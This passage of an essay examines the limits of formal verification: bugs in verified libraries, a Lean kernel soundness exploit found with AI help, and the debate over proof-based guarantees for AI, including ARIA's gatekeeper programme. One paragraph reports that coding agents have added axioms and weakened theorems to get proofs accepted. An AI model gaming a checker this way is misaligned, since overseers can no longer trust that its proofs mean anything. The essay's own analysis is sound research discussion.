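*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that advertises formal verification. Nine were in unverified code. One of these, a byte-order mistake, caused decryption failures in the messaging service Signal, and another let a counter overflow and repeat nonces. The other four were in specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant and a false proof about how one library converts data into bytes.

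Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* acknowledges bugs in unverified wrappers and interfaces, but maintains that large verified components have remained free of them. Symbolic Software, Kobeissi's company, disputes this in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026). The two companies disagree partly about what counts as verified code. As with IronFleet, a faulty specification can leave the running program unharmed, but it still weakens the guarantee because the next programmer could introduce a matching mistake that would pass verification.

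The nine bugs in unverified code break the environment link, and a proof that extended to that code could have caught many of them. The other four break the specification link. Refining a specification that contains a wrong constant produces code with the same wrong constant. Comparing the specification with the published standard, or running it on the standard's examples, is more likely to reveal the error. The count of 13 is weak evidence of whether verification made these libraries safer, because Kobeissi did not search an unverified library in the same way. Kobeissi also examined Amazon's partly verified library and found the same types of failure, though the two projects differed considerably in how clearly they told users what the proofs cover.

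### An AI-written library with a machine-checked proof

In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a tester had Claude attack the library. The tester first removed all theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up because it knew the code was verified. Claude then ran the library on 105 million generated inputs over about 19 hours.

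It found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two bugs elsewhere:

- The part that reads ZIP archives trusts the size stated in the file. A 156-byte archive that claims to contain an enormous file makes the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this part.
- Lean's *runtime*, the ordinary C++ code that every Lean program uses when it runs, miscalculates how much memory to reserve. For an array of n bytes it reserves n + 24. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number the machine can hold, the sum wraps around to 23, and the program may then write far beyond the 23 bytes it has.

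The first bug is a failure of the environment link, since unverified code passed on a stated size that nobody had checked. A further proof requiring that this size not exceed the size of the file could have caught it. The second is a failure of execution. In a proof, n + 24 is always greater than n, but on the machine it may not be. Another level of refinement for lean-zip would have revealed this only if it included the runtime, much as the seL4 team continued its proofs down to the binary code.

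The clean result for the verified code is only limited evidence that the proofs helped. Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without proofs, so the language may explain the result better than the proofs do. The tester also did not run the same attack on ordinary zlib for comparison. In addition, the theorem quoted above would hold for a library that "compressed" every file by leaving it unchanged. lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format, but the example shows why users should read the theorems before relying on the word "verified".

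### A false theorem that two checkers accepted

All the proofs in Lean depend on its *kernel*, a small program that checks every step. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The kernel accepted the disproof, which used no extra axioms, and so did Nanoda, a checker written independently of the kernel.

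The disproof exploited a kernel bug that allowed anything to be proved, including 0 = 1. Kumar had produced the disproof with the help of AI, according to the developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Another programmer traced the bug three days later, and the developers had a fix within an hour of the report. The second checker did not have this bug, but according to a Lean (2026) release note, the disproof also exploited a separate fault in that checker. A few days earlier, the developers had fixed a different kernel bug, credited in Lean (2026) to a programmer working with GPT-5.6 Sol.

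In this case the fault is in the tool, and adding refinement levels would not help because the same kernel checks them all. Independent checkers help against accidental errors, since two programs are unlikely to fail in the same way on the same proof. They protect less well against a person or model that searches for a fault in each. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, as expecting more such cases because AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

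The bug is no reason to doubt ordinary Lean proofs, because triggering it required code written to trick the kernel, and nobody has reported a proof written in good faith that relied on it. The risk is greater when a model writes both the plan and the proof and is rewarded when the checker accepts the proof, since coding agents have already tried adding axioms and weakening theorems to get hard proofs accepted. Such a forgery is also less likely to be noticed. A disproof of a famous conjecture attracts experts who want to know how it works, but probably nobody would examine a forged proof that a refund plan pays only once, because everybody would expect that result.

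## The dispute over what a proof about a model shows about the world

Most of the bugs in the three verified distributed systems arose because the environment did not behave as the proofs assumed. An engineer may blame each bug on a careless assumption that can be corrected. Since the 1970s, critics have argued more generally that a proof can relate formal descriptions only to each other, not to the world. Researchers now argue about the same point in AI, where some hope to prove that powerful systems will do no serious harm.

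### Three arguments against program verification

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argue in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, retell it in their own terms, generalise it and use it, finding many of the mistakes as they do. They argue that mathematicians cannot come to believe proofs about programs in this way, because those proofs are long and shallow and nobody will read them. They add that real specifications are too messy (the French national railway's payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates) and change too often. They predict that a verifier run on a real program will never print "VERIFIED".

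That prediction was wrong, as the metro software, seL4 and CompCert show, and a small program can now check a proof that nobody reads. But De Millo and colleagues are still right that, because requirements are informal and programs are formal, getting from one to the other takes an informal step that no proof can cover. They also argue that agreement between a program and its specification means little if somebody has adjusted one to fit the other. This is a bigger worry when a language model writes both. If the model takes "refund" to mean a voucher in both the specification and the plan, the proof will succeed even though the customer gets a voucher instead of money.

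*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) begins with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The radar signals were reflecting off the rising Moon, a possibility the designers had not foreseen. Officers doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York.

Smith argues that logicians have a precise theory of how programs and specifications relate to a model, but nobody has a theory of how the model relates to the world. A "correctness" proof therefore shows only what Smith calls *relative consistency* between a program and a specification, both written in terms of the same model. Simulations are also built from models, so they have the same limit. This applies to the tests of Soteria, which used simulated customers.

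Fetzer (1988) argues in *Program verification* that we can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, which we can know about only from experience. Fetzer concludes that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

### What the replies settle

In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten verification researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called Fetzer's article ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous, and denied that their field claimed any absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that the computer scientist Tony Hoare had claimed one, by writing that we can deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it. A mathematician later pointed out that people often quoted Hoare's sentence without the words "in any given environment".

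In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Jon Barwise accuses both sides of sometimes confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. Verification is applied mathematics, so its theorems tell us about the world to the extent that the model fits. Models of computers fit unusually well because people build the machines and understand them. It is harder to model a computer system's users and surroundings, and Barwise calls modelling the solar system "a piece of cake" by comparison. Hoare's sentence is ambiguous in the same way, since the deduction is possible only if "environment" means a mathematical description rather than the real surroundings.

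Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, makes a similar reply. Newton's laws fail for electrons, but they are good enough to land people on the Moon, and physicists routinely prove theorems from them. On this view, Fetzer's argument works only against somebody who wants to stop testing. The seL4 team still tests the code it assumes is correct in its proofs, the kernel's speed, and whether the kernel's interface is what the team intended. Paulson also explains why testing cannot replace proof. A driver can generalise from a short test drive, but a program can be like a car that runs well until exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it.

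These replies answer the charge that verification is pointless, but they don't show that any particular model fits the world. Scientists had tested Newton's laws for almost three centuries before the Moon landings, whereas an airline may have written its contract for a payment tool only last month, leaving little time to test it.

Proofs do make such assumptions easier to test, because somebody has to write them down. Smith concedes that attempting a proof forces people to spell out their model and often exposes bugs, but sees no reason to think it would have revealed the problem with the Moon. He is right about a proof that stops at the specification, but a satisfaction argument for the goal "warn only of real attacks" would have needed a premise such as "only missiles return echoes like these". That premise is false, and a reviewer might have asked what else reflects radar, though nothing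 would have forced them to.

The two sides now largely agree on what a proof shows. Nancy Leveson, who signed the angry letter of 1989, wrote in a later column, quoted by egdaylight, that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", which is close to Smith's phrase.

### Where the formal part stops

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave locate the informal step precisely, in the ordinary-language rules for recognising what each basic term refers to. They call the pairing of a term with its rule a *designation*. One of Jackson's examples is

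Mother(x, y) ≅ x is the genetic mother of y

The left side can appear in proofs, but a person has to apply the right side by looking at the world. The word "genetic" is included because "mother" alone leaves open whether stepmothers count.

Some familiar words make poor basic terms. Jackson rejects "flight" for an airline system because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two flights can be combined into one. Similar ambiguity would affect Soteria's rule that nobody may cancel a reservation after flying part of it. If a plane turns back and lands where it started, it is unclear under the rule whether its passengers have flown.

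Engineers can introduce further terms by *definition*, but a definition adds no new connection to the world. Jackson defines a warehouse's expected stock as the sum of all recorded deliveries and withdrawals. The actual stock needs its own designation, because somebody has to count what is on the shelves. Equating the two is an assertion about the world, that nothing is stolen or lost. The gluing invariant in the refund model, which equates the money sent with the customer's credit, is also an assertion about the world, although it looks like a definition.

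Jackson recommends using as few designated terms as possible and choosing those that people can recognise most reliably. A claim that a system meets its requirements can be no more accurate than the designations it depends on.

### A patient who is better off

"The customer has the 120 euros" is a much easier goal to designate than "The patient is better off", because anyone with access to the account can check the balance and the transactions.

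Suppose a hospital uses an agent to schedule pain medication. An engineer might designate a pain score, the number from 0 to 10 that a patient gives when a nurse asks, and define "better off" as a lower score after a week. Given assumptions about the drug, a prover could then show that the plan makes patients better off. But the plan might sedate them so heavily that they sleep through the week and report no pain when woken. The engineer can add designations for hours awake and for whether the patient can walk, each of which rules out a bad plan that somebody has thought of.

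Unreliable scores also limit what a proof can show about pain. If 3 in 100 patients with lower scores are in as much pain as before, a proof that every score falls supports the claim of less pain for only 97 in 100.

A treatment makes a patient better off if they do better than they would have done without it. Nobody can observe the same patient both ways, so the engineer cannot write a recognition rule for this in a single patient, however carefully they word it. A randomised trial can compare groups of patients, which supports a claim about averages. The hospital could therefore usefully prove that the agent stays within the doses tested in a trial, but it would have to rely on the trial rather than the proof for the claim that those doses help.

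### Guarantees for AI systems

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose designing AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Such a system has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces evidence that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. This is the structure of a satisfaction argument, with the world model serving as the domain assumptions.

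Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) goes further and calls such proofs the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. One of its examples is a DNA synthesizer that comes with a proof that it cannot make dangerous DNA.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that engineers have never had proofs like this about physical systems, although such proofs would be extremely valuable. For the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to check the onboard software for internal faults, but the check did not cover the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

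Human biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating a whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. A whole-body simulation would also need data about the body's starting state, and mapping a millionth of one human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. Some harms are hard even to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody shows it out of context, so it is unclear whether a specification against misinformation should forbid it.

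Dickson's last objection would apply even to a perfect model. A buyer who receives a valid proof about a DNA machine still has to establish that the proof describes the physical machine in front of them, with no hidden changes to its circuits. If a chatbot runs on somebody else's server, the buyer cannot inspect the machine at all.

### Narrow properties and cautious models

Dickson's essay treats the guarantees as promises of zero failures. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification may instead limit the probability of harm. The correction is fair, and it makes the guarantee easier to meet. But that probability is calculated from the world model, so if the model leaves out the Moon, the result is an underestimate of the risk instead of a false guarantee that harm will never happen.

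A stronger answer is to prove something narrower. One commenter on Dickson's essay points out that nobody needs to simulate a body to stop a machine from making certain known pathogens. The machine could accept only sequences on a list approved by biosafety experts, and engineers would prove that it refuses everything else. Most of the model then describes a machine people have designed, which they can model well. The experts' judgement about which sequences are harmless becomes a domain assumption, and it may be wrong, particularly about sequences that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

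Proponents also suggest *sound overapproximations*, which are models that allow everything the real system might do and usually more. A proof about such a model holds for the real system even though the model is crude. The difficulty is to keep the model cautious without ruling out every useful action, as a simplified example about drug doses shows. Suppose a drug works at concentrations of at least 4 milligrams per litre and becomes toxic above 10. The concentration is the dose D divided by a volume V that differs between patients. If the model allows any V from 30 to 60 litres, a dose has to satisfy

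4 × 60 ≤ D ≤ 10 × 30

so anything from 240 to 300 milligrams is safe and effective for everyone. If a more cautious engineer allows volumes down to 20 litres, the upper limit falls to 200 and no dose meets both conditions. The agent can still be proved safe if it gives 200 milligrams, or nothing, but some patients will then get no benefit. Measuring each patient's volume first would solve the problem, because a better measurement permits a narrower model.

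Critics doubt that anyone can produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by Nora Ammann, asks how one would do it, and what share of valuable work would remain if AI were limited to tasks that people can verify. A model in which any sentence might persuade anyone of anything is conservative, but no useful chatbot would satisfy a specification based on it.

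Another commenter on the same post approves of monitoring AI systems while they run, but says it would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. This is mistaken because the guarantee depends on the world model being right, and a monitor can check for signs that it is wrong. At Thule, a monitor might have checked how long the echoes took to return, which is about two and a half seconds from the Moon and a small fraction of a second from a missile within range. This would have helped only if the radar could match each echo to its pulse and somebody had thought to check the timing.

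### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). When it began in 2024, its aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, which checks a proof before letting the AI's output affect the world.

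The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models were improving so fast that training specialised ones no longer made sense. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for that training to tools for writing and checking formal models. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for systems such as power grids and air traffic control.

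The programme's stated reasons for starting with software are that AI progressed quickly and that feedback comes faster there, not that the critics were right. It still intends to reach medical devices, energy and clinical trials, but software is where Smith and Dickson would expect verification to work best. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who dismisses the biological proposals as far beyond current science in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also favours using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work.

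Ammann's thesis accepts several of the critics' points. As AI takes over the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit. A buyer needs good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system they are buying, which was Dickson's last objection. For scientific models of the climate or epidemics, the thesis suggests the aim might shift from correctness to consistency. It also proposes to limit the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. The world model has to predict that outcome, which nobody can observe in a single patient who was treated.

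The thesis sets out plans and open questions for a programme due to end in late 2027. It reports no results from a working system built by the programme. Its evidence that the approach can work comes from HACMS, an earlier American defence programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter that carries people. This evidence supports the plans for cybersecurity but gives little support to those for medicine.

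### What would change each side's mind

Both sides accept that a proof is about a model. They disagree about how much people can achieve with models they are able to build and check, which is partly a question for experiment:

| Disagreement | Evidence for the proponents | Evidence for the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Can a narrow property prevent a broad harm? | Skilled testers fail for years to get a dangerous sequence out of a certified DNA machine | Testers assemble one from pieces on the approved list |
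| Does a cautious model leave useful options? | A certified controller runs a power grid about as cheaply as people do | It has to hand over to a backup controller most days |
| Can people tell how well a model fits? | Failures are as rare as the certificates predict | Failures are much more common, with causes the model left out |

Dickson's forecast about AI assistance can also be tested. He expected AI to help with proofs, but not with models and specifications until it was too late. AI has since helped with proofs, as the proofs for 123 libraries show. The forecast about models would be in doubt if AI-built models of physical systems began to predict new measurements within their stated error.

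A clean record is weak evidence about very rare failures, such as head-on collisions on a metro line. Being 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million independent runs takes about three million runs without a failure. Nobody can collect such a record for a catastrophe that must not happen even once. Smith made this point about missile defence, which nobody wanted to test in a real war. In such cases, the evidence has to come from testing each of the model's assumptions separately, and the two sides will probably continue to disagree about whether the list of assumptions is complete.
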